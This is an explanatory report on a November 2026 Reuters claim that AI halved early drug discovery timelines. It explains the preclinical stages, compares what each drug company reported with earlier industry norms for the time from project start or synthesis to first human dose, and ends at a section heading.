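# The November 2026 claim that AI halved early drug discovery timelines, compared with preclinical industry norms

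## What has to happen before a new drug is first given to people?

Before doctors can give a new drug to people in a clinical trial, researchers have to choose something in the body for it to act on, find a molecule that does so, and modify that molecule until it could plausibly serve as a drug. They then have to show, in the laboratory and in animals, that a first human dose is reasonably safe. In November 2026 Reuters reported, in a story that Ya Libnan republished as *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says*, that AI had cut the time for such work by as much as half at some of the largest drug companies. The period being halved depends on when each company starts and stops measuring.

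"AI" covers several kinds of software here. Some models predict a molecule's properties from its structure, others propose new structures, and language models read papers or draft documents. The steps below are for small-molecule drugs, which chemists make and patients mostly take as tablets.

### From a target to a lead

A project begins with a target, which is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, through which a drug could change the course of a disease. Researchers look for evidence that the target matters, for instance in the genes of people who have the disease, and then validate it by interfering with it and observing the effects. *Principles of early drug discovery* (Hughes, Rees and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of mice that lack a receptor called P2X7. The mice did not develop the heightened pain that follows inflammation or nerve damage, but they still felt ordinary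 pain, which is roughly the effect a painkiller should have. The stage ends when a company judges the evidence good enough to pay for a search for molecules that act on the target.

AI helps researchers choose a drug's target mainly by connecting scattered facts. BenevolentAI, a London company, used software that reads the biomedical literature to pick an enzyme, PDE10, as a target for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. The company's chief scientific officer said no paper had explicitly proposed the link, according to *How AI is transforming drug discovery*, a July 2024 feature in The Pharmaceutical Journal.

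The start of a project only roughly marks when work on a drug begins. Much of the evidence for a target comes from university laboratories before any company opens a project, and a timeline measured from the project's start leaves out this earlier work.

The next step is to search for hits, which are molecules that show the wanted effect on the target in a first test. Biologists build an assay, a laboratory test that gives a signal when a molecule acts on the target, and robots run a library of compounds through it. Companies usually screen 200,000 to more than a million compounds, according to Hughes and colleagues. Many apparent hits are false. In one assay they describe, which relies on a flash of light, 2 to 3% of compounds typically appear to block the receptor, but a compound that only interferes with the flash gives the same result. Chemists therefore retest the hits, discard compounds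 known to give false results and sort the rest into families of similar structure. The stage ends when they have a few families worth working on.

Software can screen far more molecules than robots can. *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design*, a 2026 review, estimates that there are between 10²⁰ and 10²⁴ drug-like molecules with up to 30 atoms, too many to ever make and test. Models that predict how well a molecule will bind let a team screen some of these on a computer and send only the most promising ones to the laboratory.

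Hits usually make poor drugs, so chemists turn them into leads by finding out why and fixing the worst problems. Hughes and colleagues describe a project whose hits blocked the intended receptor but also acted on 30 of the 63 other receptors and transporters in a test panel. The chemists suspected a chemical group that all the hits shared, and when they changed it, the new compounds were just as potent and more selective. The stage ends with a lead, a compound that is potent and selective enough, and lasts long enough in an animal's blood, to try in an animal model of the disease. Property-prediction models can help at this stage too, by estimating which variants will dissolve, cross the gut wall or stick to the wrong protein.

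### Lead optimisation and the design-make-test cycle

In lead optimisation, chemists improve a promising molecule, called a lead, until it is fit to be a drug candidate. In the same project, the leads still blocked hERG, a channel that the heart needs to keep its rhythm, and too little of an oral dose reached the blood. Chemists dealt with both problems by modifying the molecules further. One of the later compounds bound the receptor tightly, and over 40% of an oral dose reached the bloodstream in rats and about 80% in dogs.

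Chemists get there by trial and correction, in rounds called design-make-test cycles. In each round they design new molecules, make them and test them in the laboratory; many authors add "analyse" or "learn" as a fourth step. With older methods a team can need dozens of rounds, according to *Digital Alchemy*, a 2025 review of machine learning in the field.

To see why it takes so many, suppose a company has a lead, compound A, that blocks an enzyme involved in asthma. The team wants a molecule that blocks half of the enzyme's activity at a concentration below 100 nanomolar (nM); the lower the concentration, the stronger the drug. The team also wants the molecule's solubility in water to be above 100 micromolar (µM), the target that Hughes and colleagues give.

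| Compound | What the chemists changed | Concentration that blocks half the activity | Solubility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starting point | 500 nM | 300 µM |
| B | A plus a greasy ring | 40 nM | 15 µM |
| C | B plus a polar group on the exposed end | 60 nM | 140 µM |
| D | B plus a polar group on the ring | 900 nM | 250 µM |

1. *Design.* A model of the enzyme shows an empty, water-repelling pocket beside the place where A binds. The chemists draw B, which is A with a greasy ring that should fill the pocket.
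2. *Make.* They synthesise B.
3. *Test.* B is more than ten times as potent as A, but its solubility has collapsed, because the ring that likes the pocket dislikes water. Much of a tablet of B might pass through the gut undissolved.
4. *Analyse.* The ring is worth keeping if something else can restore the solubility. A polar group, one that attracts water, might do it, and the question is where to put it.

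In the second round, chemists try the polar group in two places. In D it sits on the ring, inside the pocket, where it spoils the fit. In C it sits on the end that sticks out into the water, where it barely reduces potency. C meets both goals, but liver enzymes destroy it too fast when the chemists test it, so a third round begins.

AI can help with every step of this loop. *Deep Generative AI for Multi-Target Therapeutic Design*, a 2025 review, describes models that propose molecules in the design step, filter out those that would be hard to make, and replace some of the laboratory tests. The results then go back into the models. In the invented case, a good solubility model would have flagged B before anyone made it, and a generative model might have proposed C at the start, saving the team a full round. Saving a round matters because making a new compound is laborious. It takes around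 six reaction steps on average, according to *Query Matters*, a 2026 paper on how to choose which molecules to make next. The team would still have had to make and test C, since the prediction could be wrong.

Real projects have to balance many more than two properties. *Artificial intelligence-driven drug discovery*, a 2026 review, describes one in which Perron and colleagues had data on 881 molecules and 11 criteria to satisfy at once. They trained a model for each criterion, used a design algorithm to generate 150 virtual compounds that looked good on all of them, and synthesized 11 of these compounds, which met an average of 9.5 criteria. This is a strong result for the quality of the molecules, given so few syntheses, but it does not show how much time the project saved.

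### From the drug candidate to the first dose

Lead optimisation ends when the company chooses its drug candidate (also called a development candidate or preclinical candidate), the single molecule that it will prepare for human trials. By then the team has usually tested hundreds of compounds to get from hits to one or two finalists. Before choosing, it checks whether the finalists damage DNA, how animals behave after a dose, whether repeated dosing changes how the body handles the drug, and whether the substance is chemically stable. AI predictions of toxicity can help rank the finalists. Hughes and colleagues estimate that only about one small-molecule project in ten gets as far as a candidate.

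Companies decide for themselves when to choose a candidate, and no regulator sets the date. Hughes and colleagues note that companies differ in when they carry out the last checks. This matters for any claim about speed, because a company that moves a check from before the choice to after it will choose its candidate sooner without reaching the clinic any sooner.

Next come IND-enabling studies, the formal safety, manufacturing and formulation work that a company does before it asks to test the drug in people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the expected safety work in *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* (2010), an international guideline. Researchers examine the drug's effects on the heart and circulation, the nervous system and breathing. They also give repeated doses to two mammal species, including one non-rodent, in principle for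 at least as long as the planned human trial will last. The results show which organs the drug harms, at what dose, and whether the harm reverses, and researchers use them to set a safe starting dose for people. Meanwhile, other teams work out how to make the drug in consistent batches and in a form that people can take. The stage ends when the data can support an application. Software that spots safety risks early can help a company avoid candidates that would fail at this stage, but it does not shorten the animal dosing.

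Before testing a new drug in people in the US, a company must file an investigational new drug application, or IND. The IND is technically a request for an exemption from the federal ban on shipping unapproved drugs across state lines, and FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application* explains that it lifts the ban for the trial. It must contain the animal data, manufacturing information, detailed trial plans, and the qualifications of the doctors who will run the trial. After filing, the company must wait a fixed period while the FDA reviews the file for safety. The obvious use for AI at this stage is drafting documents. Reuters counted preparing regulatory filings among the "less glamorous" uses that the big companies say they have now moved beyond.

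After the waiting period ends, an ethics board still has to review the trial, hospitals have to sign contracts, and volunteers have to enrol before anyone receives the drug. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) lists all three as sources of delay after the IND. "Entering the clinic" here means the first dose in people, which starts the first human trial. AI can help to choose trial participants, but the example in The Pharmaceutical Journal is a mid-stage trial of a GSK hepatitis B drug, well past the first dose.

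### Where the clocks start and stop

Four time spans cover this route. The time to candidate runs from the start of a project to the choice of a drug candidate. The time from candidate to clinic runs from that choice to the first dose in people. The time to clinic is the sum of these two. The time from synthesis to clinic runs from making a molecule to its first dose in people.

```
Project         Molecule        Candidate         IND                 First dose
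start           made            chosen            filed               in people
|               |               |                 |                   |
|<----- time to candidate ----->|<-- time from candidate to clinic -->|
|<------------------------- time to clinic -------------------------->|
                |<---------- time from synthesis to clinic ---------->|
```

The drawing shows the order of events but is not to scale. The position of the "molecule made" mark can also vary, because the researchers in each study choose which molecule to count from. They may count from the first compound the chemists made for the project or from the first batch of the compound that later became the drug, and there can be many design-make-test cycles between the two.

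Time to candidate and time to clinic need to be kept separate, because halving only the first shortens the second by less than half. Let C be the time to candidate and D the time from candidate to clinic, so the time to clinic is C + D. If AI halves C and leaves D unchanged, it saves C/2, which is C / (2(C + D)) of the total. That share is less than one half whenever D is greater than zero. If C and D were equal, halving C would shorten the time to clinic by only a quarter.

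### "Discovery", "preclinical" and "early-stage"

Published figures seldom use these four names. They usually refer to "discovery", "preclinical work" or "the early stage", and authors define each term differently. The definition of "discovery" varies least. Roy (2018), in *Early Probe and Drug Discovery in Academia*, defines it as the period from the selection of a target to the selection of a development candidate, and most writers use a similar definition.

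"Preclinical" is much more ambiguous. Broadly, it covers everything before the first human trial, and *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design* uses this sense when it starts its "preclinical drug discovery pipeline" at the choice of a target. Narrowly, it covers only the work after lead optimisation. *Past, Present, and Future Perspectives on Computer-Aided Drug Design Methodologies*, a 2023 review, places the preclinical phase after the search for hits and leads, and FDA's *Step 2*, a page for patients, uses the word for the safety testing that precedes human trials. Hughes and colleagues use both senses in the same article, calling target identification a preclinical stage and writing a page later that the finished development candidate will "progress into preclinical".

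A "preclinical" norm may therefore cover the whole time from the start of a drug project to the first human trial, or little more than the time from choosing a drug candidate to that trial. Comparing a company's time to reach a candidate with the narrower kind of norm means comparing two stages of work that do not overlap.

Reuters used "early-stage" for the design of molecules and their path to the clinic, whereas the FDA uses it for a later step, the first trials in people. The FDA is more exact when it has a target to meet. The pilot programme that FDA (2026) described in September aims to shorten the time from the start of IND-enabling activities to the start of the first human trial. That is close to the time from candidate to clinic, which differs only by including any gap between a company choosing its candidate and starting those activities.

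## What did the drug companies say in November 2026?

Seven large drug companies told Reuters in November 2026 that they now use AI to design and select new molecules. Only Novartis and Novo Nordisk gave old and new figures for how long part of that work takes. Sanofi gave a forecast and one example from a drug already in clinical development. GSK, Bristol Myers Squibb, Eli Lilly and AstraZeneca gave no time figures in the story. None of the figures covers the full time it takes to reach the clinic, which Reuters reported AI had cut by as much as half.

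### The opening claim

Reuters published the story on 19 or 20 November. It includes remarks that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made at the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November. By 21:23 Beijing time on 20 November, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 had posted its own version, *十年磨一药被砍到两年，制药业迎来AI风暴* (2026), crediting Reuters. Ya Libnan republished the full English text the same day.

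Reuters opened its article by reporting that AI had sped up early-stage work in 2026 at some of the world's largest drug companies. The companies' top scientists said the time they need "to produce new molecules and move them into the clinic" had fallen "by as much as half". That figure describes the best result, so a typical project may have saved much less. The opening also doesn't specify how many of the seven companies came close to that.

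The sentence is also unclear about when the period it describes starts. Producing new molecules could begin when a company opens a project or when its chemists first make a compound. Reuters was describing the time to clinic in the first case and the time from synthesis to clinic in the second, both of which include the IND-enabling studies.

The headline, "AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines", makes a narrower claim than the first sentence. Most writers define discovery as ending when a company chooses its drug candidate. The Novartis figure ends there too, so the headline fits the companies' evidence better. The article gives no figure for the longer period implied by "into the clinic", though one of the scientists may have given Reuters one that wasn't published.

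### What each company said

The table lists one claim about timelines for each company that made one. AstraZeneca and Bristol Myers Squibb made theirs on earnings calls in late April 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *From drug development to M&A, Big Pharmas showcase AI’s ‘measurable impact’*. The rest of the table comes from the November story.

| Company | Work covered | Before | After | Kind of claim |
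|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novartis | Project start to drug candidate | 3 years on average | About 18 months to 2 years | Reported result |
| Novo Nordisk | Design-make-test cycles | About 8 cycles of 8 weeks each | 3 cycles of 4 weeks each | Reported result |
| AstraZeneca | Identifying molecular structures that could become drugs | Not given | Half the earlier time | Reported result (April) |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Selecting targets and designing molecules | Not given | Half the earlier time | Target (April) |
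| Sanofi | Early discovery, in more than 100 programmes | Not given | 20–25% less within two years, perhaps half within five | Forecast |
| GSK | None | None | None | No time figure |
| Eli Lilly | None | None | None | No time figure |

"Reported result" means the company says the change has already happened. Neither Reuters nor Fierce Biotech gave the years the companies compared or the number of projects behind any of the three reported results.

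Several of the other statements are about what AI made possible rather than how much time it saved. Novartis said AI tools helped it find five targets that it then prioritised for kidney disease. Bristol Myers Squibb said it would not have developed one of its candidates for sickle cell anaemia without its AI systems. If that is right, AI's contribution could matter more than saving a few months. But the claim is hard for outsiders to check because nobody can rerun the project without the software, and it includes no duration to compare with an industry norm.

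Bristol Myers Squibb already uses AI to refine molecules and to run simulations, based on its trial data, that help it decide which molecules should progress. Robert Plenge, its chief research officer, said the next step is to connect the models to laboratory automation so that the company can make good molecules faster. Making compounds is one of the slow parts of a design-make-test cycle, so some of the speed the company hopes for is still to come.

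AstraZeneca executive Sharon Barr told Reuters that there was no part of the pipeline, from discovery through development, "where we are not using AI". That describes how widely the company uses AI, but a company could use it at every step and still save little time if software cannot shorten the slowest steps.

Reuters quoted GSK and Lilly mostly about the AI companies. Tony Wood, GSK's chief scientific officer, called Anthropic "another competitor". On an earnings call in April, Luke Miels, GSK's chief executive, had said the company puts its best AI people on research and development, especially at the earliest stage, and typically buys off-the-shelf software for process and cost control. He also described using AI to spot overlooked uses for medicines that GSK might acquire. Fierce Biotech did not report him claiming any time saving.

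Aliza Apple runs Lilly's TuneLab, which gives smaller biotech companies access to some of Lilly's AI models. Of the executives, she was the most sceptical about other people's claims. Amodei and the founders of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, have said that AI can cure all disease. Apple said "It would be great for them to cure one", and that their claim overstates what the technology can do now.

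### Sanofi's forecast and its saved year

Sanofi's forecast is the hardest statement to reconcile with the opening claim. Matt Truppo, who heads computational and AI strategy for the company's research and development, expects AI to cut the time early discovery takes at Sanofi by 20% to 25% by late 2028, and perhaps by half by late 2031. Since Sanofi expects to save at most a quarter by 2028, it has presumably not halved that time already, at least across its whole portfolio.

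Truppo also said that the approach "breaks down very quickly" without data to train the models, and that it may take some time to go beyond the treatment areas where Sanofi has the most data of its own. An average across all of Sanofi's programmes could therefore hide large savings in a few diseases and almost none in others.

Sanofi said it had already saved at least a year on one drug, an experimental asthma treatment called lunsekimig. It said an AI-enabled way of translating early biology into clinical decisions let it skip a dose-selection study. In these studies, doctors usually give groups of patients different doses and compare the benefits and side effects, so that the company can pick a dose for its larger trials. The table leaves out this saving because dose-selection studies happen after the first dose in people, so skipping one doesn't shorten the time to clinic.

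Of the reported savings, this may still be the most valuable to patients, because taking a year off the trials shortens the whole project by a year, provided nothing else delays the drug. But a company that skips the comparison has to trust its prediction of the right dose, and it may discover a mistake only in a larger and more expensive trial. Sanofi did not tell Reuters that it could skip the same study for drugs other than lunsekimig.

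### What AstraZeneca and Bristol Myers Squibb had said in April

AstraZeneca had reported halving a discovery timeline seven months before the Reuters story. It devoted a slide of its 29 April earnings presentation to AI, including Reinvent, its open-source software for generating new molecular structures. According to Fierce Biotech, Reinvent has halved the time AstraZeneca needs to identify structures that could become new medicines. Chief executive Pascal Soriot told journalists that it was changing how fast the company can move "from concept to lead molecules".

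Soriot's phrase suggests that the saving covers only the work of finding a lead, before lead optimisation begins. If a company needed 12 months to find a lead and another 24 to turn it into a drug candidate, halving the first part would save 6 of the 36 months, or a sixth. These numbers are invented because AstraZeneca did not say how long the work took before the saving.

AstraZeneca also hopes that a system called the AI Development Agent will ultimately halve the time it spends on a later stage known as chemistry, manufacturing and controls, the work of producing a drug reliably and to a consistent quality. Some of this work has to happen before the first human trial, so of all the companies' statements, this is the most relevant to the time from candidate to clinic. But manufacturing work runs alongside the animal studies, so finishing it sooner would bring the first dose forward only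 where manufacturing, rather than the animal studies, was delaying the project.

Chris Boerner, the chief executive of Bristol Myers Squibb, told analysts on 30 April that the company aims to use AI to halve the time it takes to select targets and design molecules. Fierce Biotech did not mention a deadline for this goal, and in November Reuters did not report any progress towards it.

Bristol Myers Squibb's goal also covers an earlier stage of work than some other measures would. The company could meet part of the goal by cutting target selection from a year to six months, for example, but the time to candidate would not change if measured from when researchers have a target.

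Boerner also expects a 30% reduction in "cycle times" compared with a few years ago. He was talking about the later stages of development, where his company uses AI to streamline clinical operations, not the design-make-test cycles that Novo Nordisk counted. In March, the company had signed a deal with Faro to use AI in designing and drafting clinical trials.

### From forecast to reported result

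Fourteen months before the November story, Reuters' *AI-driven drug discovery picks up as FDA pushes to reduce animal testing* (2025) reported that 11 experts from contract research firms, biotech companies and brokerages thought timelines and costs could fall by at least half within the next three to five years. They were counting on both the use of AI and a reduction in animal testing, so even if their forecast came true, only part of the saving would be due to AI.

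By January 2026, the forecast no longer included animal testing. Reuters' *Factbox-Pharma sector doubles down on AI amid hopes of slashing costs, timelines* (2026) stated that machine learning alone "could halve" early-stage timelines and costs, again within three to five years. It listed better planning of clinical trials as one way to do this, along with finding targets and designing molecules.

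On 30 September 2026, Pinching (2026) still wrote in *Bold rush* that experts expected early-stage timelines and costs to halve over the next three to five years. Counted from that date, the period ends between 2029 and 2031, a year later than if counted from September 2025 (2028 to 2030). About seven weeks after the article, Reuters reported that some companies had already cut the time by as much as half.

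The forecasts were about early-stage development in general, and most versions also covered its cost. The companies' results cover shorter stretches of work at a few firms, and their figures are maximums, stated as "as much as." The forecasts and the results can therefore both be right, and the industry did not achieve in seven weeks what it had expected to take years. Truppo's forecast for Sanofi is close to the earlier one, since it puts a possible halving in 2031.

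Claims that the saving had already arrived predate November. AstraZeneca made one in April, and a much larger one followed in July, when Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) covered a survey of 80 biopharma leaders and insiders by the investment bank TD Cowen. The survey found that AI was cutting preclinical costs and timelines by as much as 70%. This is another upper limit, and insiders' beliefs about their own industry are weaker evidence than a company's records of when its projects started and finished. "Preclinical" is also ambiguous, so it is unclear which stages of work the 70% covers.

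Even the same person can use very different figures. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Fiona Marshall, Novartis's president of biomedical research, had suggested AI could eventually take five years off the average discovery timeline. In November she told Reuters that Novartis projects used to take three years on average to reach a drug candidate. The five-year saving is longer than that whole period, so in January she must have meant a longer process, or an industry average well above Novartis's own. Her article for the World Economic Forum's 2026 meeting, *Here's how AI is reshaping drug discovery*, suggests a broad view of the process, because the steps she thought AI could speed up included identifying disease targets, generating compounds and predicting safety.

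### The companies' interests

The executives spoke in the week Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic had opened its own laboratory and was moving into their business. Some of the scientists told Reuters that decades of experience and data give drug companies an advantage over newcomers like Anthropic. Executives making that case have a reason to present their own AI programmes as already productive. The same reason applies to the April statements, which were made to investors and journalists on earnings calls.

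The companies are also Anthropic's customers and partners. In October, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) named Bristol Myers Squibb as one of six organisations working with Anthropic on new medicines. It also announced Anthropic's own drug programmes, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Novo Nordisk uses Anthropic's models in its research, and Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, sits on Anthropic's board. Novo Nordisk and Sanofi say they do not give AI companies their proprietary data for training models.

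Nobody without a stake in the figures vouched for them in the Reuters story, though they may still be right. Sanofi's forecast of 20% to 25% deserves a little more trust, because a company that wanted only to impress would probably have chosen a larger figure. Reuters also included some less favorable evidence, such as a count of AI-enabled drug candidates that had risen only from about 117 to 129 in eight months.

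### How other outlets changed the claim

Within three days other outlets had turned the story into several claims. The boldest was 凤凰网's headline, which translates roughly as "Ten years to make a drug, cut to two". No company had told Reuters anything like this. The ten years seem to come from an industry lobby group's estimate, quoted by Reuters, that bringing a drug to market takes 10 to 15 years. The two years look like the upper end of Novartis's new time to candidate. If so, the headline compares a whole project, including the human trials, with only its first part.

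The article itself is more accurate than that headline, and it reproduces the company figures correctly. But it lists all seven companies as having greatly sped up early research this year and cut the time to the clinic by up to half. Reuters wrote that "some" of the largest companies sped up, and named the seven as companies that now use AI for more than paperwork. The Chinese version makes it look as if GSK and Lilly shared in the saving, though neither gave a figure.

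On 23 November, 东方财富网's *全球大型药企称人工智能正在缩短药物研发周期* (2026) carried only the opening claim and the list of companies. The Chinese text has "synthesise" where Reuters wrote "produce", so a reader would think the claim covers the time from synthesising the molecule to reaching the clinic. The item omits all the company figures, so the reader could not check that interpretation against them.

The headline of a Taiwanese version, 康 (2026), *全球跨國藥廠擴大導入AI 初期藥物研發時程砍半*, says that early drug research timelines have been halved. The first paragraph says only that AI is expected to shorten early discovery by up to 50% within five years. This seems to be Truppo's forecast for Sanofi, applied to the whole industry. The article leaves out his "perhaps" when it discusses Sanofi itself. It does warn that halving early research would not necessarily bring approval sooner.

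The most cautious retelling was *شركات الأدوية تراهن على الذكاء الاصطناعي لتسريع اكتشاف علاجات جديدة* (2026), from the Moroccan outlet Akhbarona. It dropped the claim of a halving, reported that AI had begun to speed up the early stages, and gave the Novartis figure with its correct start and end points. It also reported that Sanofi had saved a year, but not that Sanofi had skipped a dose-selection study, so a reader would naturally assume from an article about faster discovery that the year was saved in discovery.

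## How long did the way to the clinic take before AI?

Before AI, large drug companies needed about five and a half years to get from the start of a project to the first dose in people. They needed a little over two and a half years to get from making the molecule to that first dose. Other published norms range from 18 months to six and a half years, mainly because researchers start counting at different points. Most of these norms rest on small samples or on data that outsiders cannot check.

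"Before AI" here means before companies adopted the machine-learning tools that Reuters wrote about. The term is loose, since chemists were already modelling molecules on computers. The norms describe drugs that companies worked on between roughly 1980 and 2013.

### Counting from the making of the molecule

The best-documented norm comes from a study of what new drugs cost. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, surveyed ten multinational companies about 106 randomly selected compounds that the companies had discovered themselves and first tested in people between 1995 and 2007. For the 78 compounds with both dates available, an average of 31.2 months passed between when the compound was first made or isolated and when it was first tested in people.

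The measured time starts when chemists first make the compound that later goes into people, which is usually not the project's first compound. If the chemists in the invented asthma project solved their problem with a compound E, the measured time would start on the day they made E. It would leave out the search for a target and for hits, and all the work on A, B, C and D. DiMasi and colleagues chose this starting point because the work before synthesis varies so much and has "no clear starting point".

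The researchers needed the duration to estimate how long companies wait for a return on their spending. The midpoint of the 31.2 months before human testing falls 63.2 months before the midpoint of the 95.2 months of spending on trials, so they treated laboratory spending as coming five years before trial spending. Changing that gap by a year in either direction changed their estimate of laboratory costs by less than 9%.

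The figure is also a mean, so a few very slow compounds can pull it up. Of the 106 compounds in the survey, 19 were biologics, large molecules such as antibodies that companies grow in living cells, so the norm doesn't cover only the small-molecule drugs that chemists design. The companies answered in confidence, and nobody outside the research team can recompute the result.

Drug companies help fund the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, where DiMasi worked, although no outside body paid for this study. If the companies' funding influenced the result at all, it probably made the estimated duration longer. A longer timeline makes drugs look more expensive to develop, which helps companies defend high prices.

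### The fall from 52 to 31 months

The average time from synthesis to clinic had been 52.0 months in the team's previous survey. *The price of innovation* (DiMasi, Hansen and Grabowski, 2003) covered 68 compounds that ten companies first tested in people between 1983 and 1994. The average fell by 20.8 months, or 40%, between that group of drugs and the next. This happened before any company had the AI tools in the Reuters story, which matters for deciding how much of a more recent saving to credit to AI.

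The comparison is fairer than most because both surveys used the same method and measured time in the same way. Some of the fall could still come from differences in which companies responded. For the earlier survey, the team approached 24 companies, and only ten sent usable data. Some of the others had recently merged or could not easily retrieve old records. The share of biologics also rose, from 7 of 68 compounds to 19 of 106. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of this size, and the industry had probably become much faster.

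The meaning of a halving depends heavily on which of the two surveys is the baseline. Halving 52.0 months would cut 26 months, and by 2007 the average company in the survey had already made four-fifths of that cut. A company that measured itself against the 1980s could therefore claim most of a halving without doing anything unusual.

### A smaller survey of smaller companies

In 2012, the Tufts Center also published durations it had collected from seven small and mid-sized companies. Across 17 programmes, the time from first synthesis to the first dose in a person averaged 151.4 weeks (about 35 months), with a median of 133.0 weeks (about 31 months).

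DiMasi and colleagues cite the average as 37.9 months and regard it as consistent with their own. They seem to have converted 151.4 weeks to months by dividing by four. A calendar month averages about 4.35 weeks, so the figure should be about 35 months, which brings the two surveys' averages closer together.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the 17 programmes varied widely in duration, with a standard deviation of 90.0 weeks, or about 21 months. The standard error of the average is then 90/√17, or about 22 weeks, so the true average for companies of this kind could plausibly be anything from two years to nearly four. The researchers found no statistically significant differences between types of drug or areas of disease, but with 17 programmes they could have detected only very large ones. They noticed that the faster companies ran many activities in parallel and moved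 ahead before formally reaching a milestone.

It is also unclear which molecule's synthesis the 35 months are counted from. "First synthesis" in medicinal chemistry could refer to the eventual drug, as in the larger survey, or to the project's first compound. If it refers to the project's first compound, the 35 months would include much or all of lead optimisation, and the small companies would have been considerably faster than the large ones, even though the two averages are similar.

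### Counting from the start of the project

Neither survey can tell a company how long a whole project should take. For that, the usual reference is a 2010 model by Paul and colleagues, who wanted to know which steps of drug development do most to hold back the industry's productivity. They gave each step a duration, a cost and a chance of success. Kimmitt and Vieira (2020), in *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D*, a review of the literature, list the values for the steps before human trials:

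| Step | Duration | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 12 months | 80% |
| Hit to lead | 18 months | 75% |
| Lead optimisation | 24 months | 85% |
| Preclinical | 12 months | 69% |

Together these steps take 66 months, or five and a half years. The first three, which lead to a candidate, take 54 months. The last step, "preclinical" in its narrow sense, takes the candidate to the clinic in 12 months.

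The values have a respectable basis in data from 13 large companies, supplied by an industry group, the Pharmaceutical Benchmarking Forum, and in Eli Lilly's internal records. But the 66-month total is a sum of four durations assumed in a model, not an average observed across real projects. All four are multiples of half a year, which suggests rounding. Adding them also assumes that each step starts when the previous one ends. In practice, a project may wait for money or staff between steps, or a team may start one step before finishing the last.

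*Getting pharmaceutical R&D back on target* (Bunnage, 2011) reports, from the Forum's data, that a new drug takes a median of over 13 years from the start of a project to the market, with about four years in "preclinical research" and around nine in the clinical phases. On that description, a typical company would seem to reach its first human trial after about four years, a year and a half sooner than in the model.

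The difference mostly disappears once the timelines are measured from the same point. KMR Group, which runs the Forum's analyses, also gives a figure of just over nine years in *Pharmaceutical Benchmarking Forum's Cycle Time Data Reveals Challenges and Opportunities in R&D* (2012), but starts counting when a molecule first enters "GLP toxicology studies". These are formal animal safety studies that companies run before the first dose in people, under quality rules called good laboratory practice. If Bunnage's nine years start there too, his four years end shortly after the company has chosen its drug candidate.

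The model supports this reading. Its steps from preclinical to launch take 12, 18, 30, 30 and 18 months, or nine years in total. The remaining four and a half years are reasonably close to the Forum's "approximately 4". The Forum's figure is therefore best treated as the time to a candidate, and a company would need about another year to reach the clinic. The two norms are not independent, though, since Paul and colleagues used the Forum's data.

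A later release, the Pharmaceutical Benchmarking Forum's *Annual R&D General Metrics Study Highlights New Success Rate and Cycle Time* (2012), put the full process at 13.7 years. Subtracting the nine-plus years of development leaves at most 4.7 years for discovery, which the Forum defines as assay development, screening and optimisation. By that definition, discovery starts when a team begins to build its assay, so time spent choosing and validating the target may not count.

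KMR Group calculated the 13.7 years by measuring, for each phase, the drugs that completed it within a three-year window, and then combining the phases. The projects that finished screening in those years were different from the ones that finished their last trials, so the total may not match the time any single drug took. Life expectancy is calculated similarly, by combining this year's death rates at every age, even though nobody passes through all those ages in a year. The method suits a fast-changing industry because following one set of drugs from start to finish would describe laboratories as they were more than a decade earlier.

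The Forum also covers the seven companies that Reuters named in November 2026. Six had supplied data for the February 2012 analysis, and the seventh, Novo Nordisk, had joined by August. No other norm matches the Reuters story so closely. The releases give only industry-wide figures, although KMR Group mentioned "surprising differences" between the companies. Those differences matter because a slow company could halve its time just by catching up with its rivals, which leaves less room for a company that was already much faster to do the same.

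KMR Group also reported that neither discovery nor development had been getting faster. This seems to conflict with a 40% fall, but both findings may be right. DiMasi and colleagues compared drugs first tested in 1983–1994 with those first tested in 1995–2007, and looked only at the time after synthesis. KMR Group was describing the years just before 2012. The big improvement may have ended by then, or companies may have become faster after making the molecule while spending longer on finding it.

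### The six and a half years in the trade press

The trade press has circulated a longer norm, an average of 6.5 years for "discovery and preclinical testing". A timeline printed in March 2010 gives this figure without explaining when the period begins or which companies the average covers.

The article containing that timeline casts some doubt on it. It gives about ten years for a drug to get from the laboratory to American patients, with more than seven of those after human trials start. That leaves less than three years for everything earlier. Yet the stages in the timeline add up to 15 years. The simplest explanation is that the ten years start when the molecule is synthesized and the 15 years start well before that, perhaps during the search for a target. Without a stated starting point, the 6.5 years are a poor baseline, and anyone who wants a saving to look large has a reason to use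 them.

### Norms for a "preclinical" phase

The shortest norms are for a phase called "preclinical", whose starting point is often unclear. Pammolli and colleagues (2020) used by far the largest dataset, more than 50,000 projects from a commercial database called R&D Focus. Kimmitt and Vieira report that Pammolli's team found a median preclinical phase of 19 months for 2010 to 2013. Dickson and Gagnon give a similar figure, an average of 18 months with a range of one to three years.

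The nineteen-month figure is based on many projects, but the other durations from the same data are strangely short. The median first phase of human trials lasted five months, whereas DiMasi and colleagues found an average of 33.1 months. A median is often lower than an average, but seldom by that much. Kimmitt and Vieira warn that their estimates are far below the others in the literature.

The success rates suggest that Pammolli and colleagues measured a different phase from the one in the 2010 model. Only 10.5% of their projects got through the preclinical phase, compared with 69% in the model. Many of the projects in the database must have been at a stage that Paul and colleagues would still have called discovery. The measured time probably starts when a project first appears in the database as preclinical, which depends on when the company discloses it. A company that keeps its projects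 secret for longer would therefore seem to work faster.

Davis and colleagues (2011) found that preclinical development took 2.8 years for drugs and 3.7 years for preventive vaccines. The drug figure, about 34 months, is much closer to the results of surveys that count from synthesis than to Pammolli's 19 months. The consultancy McKinsey uses an even narrower definition in *Fast to first-in-human*, where preclinical development starts only when a drug candidate is nominated.

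### Why the norms disagree so much

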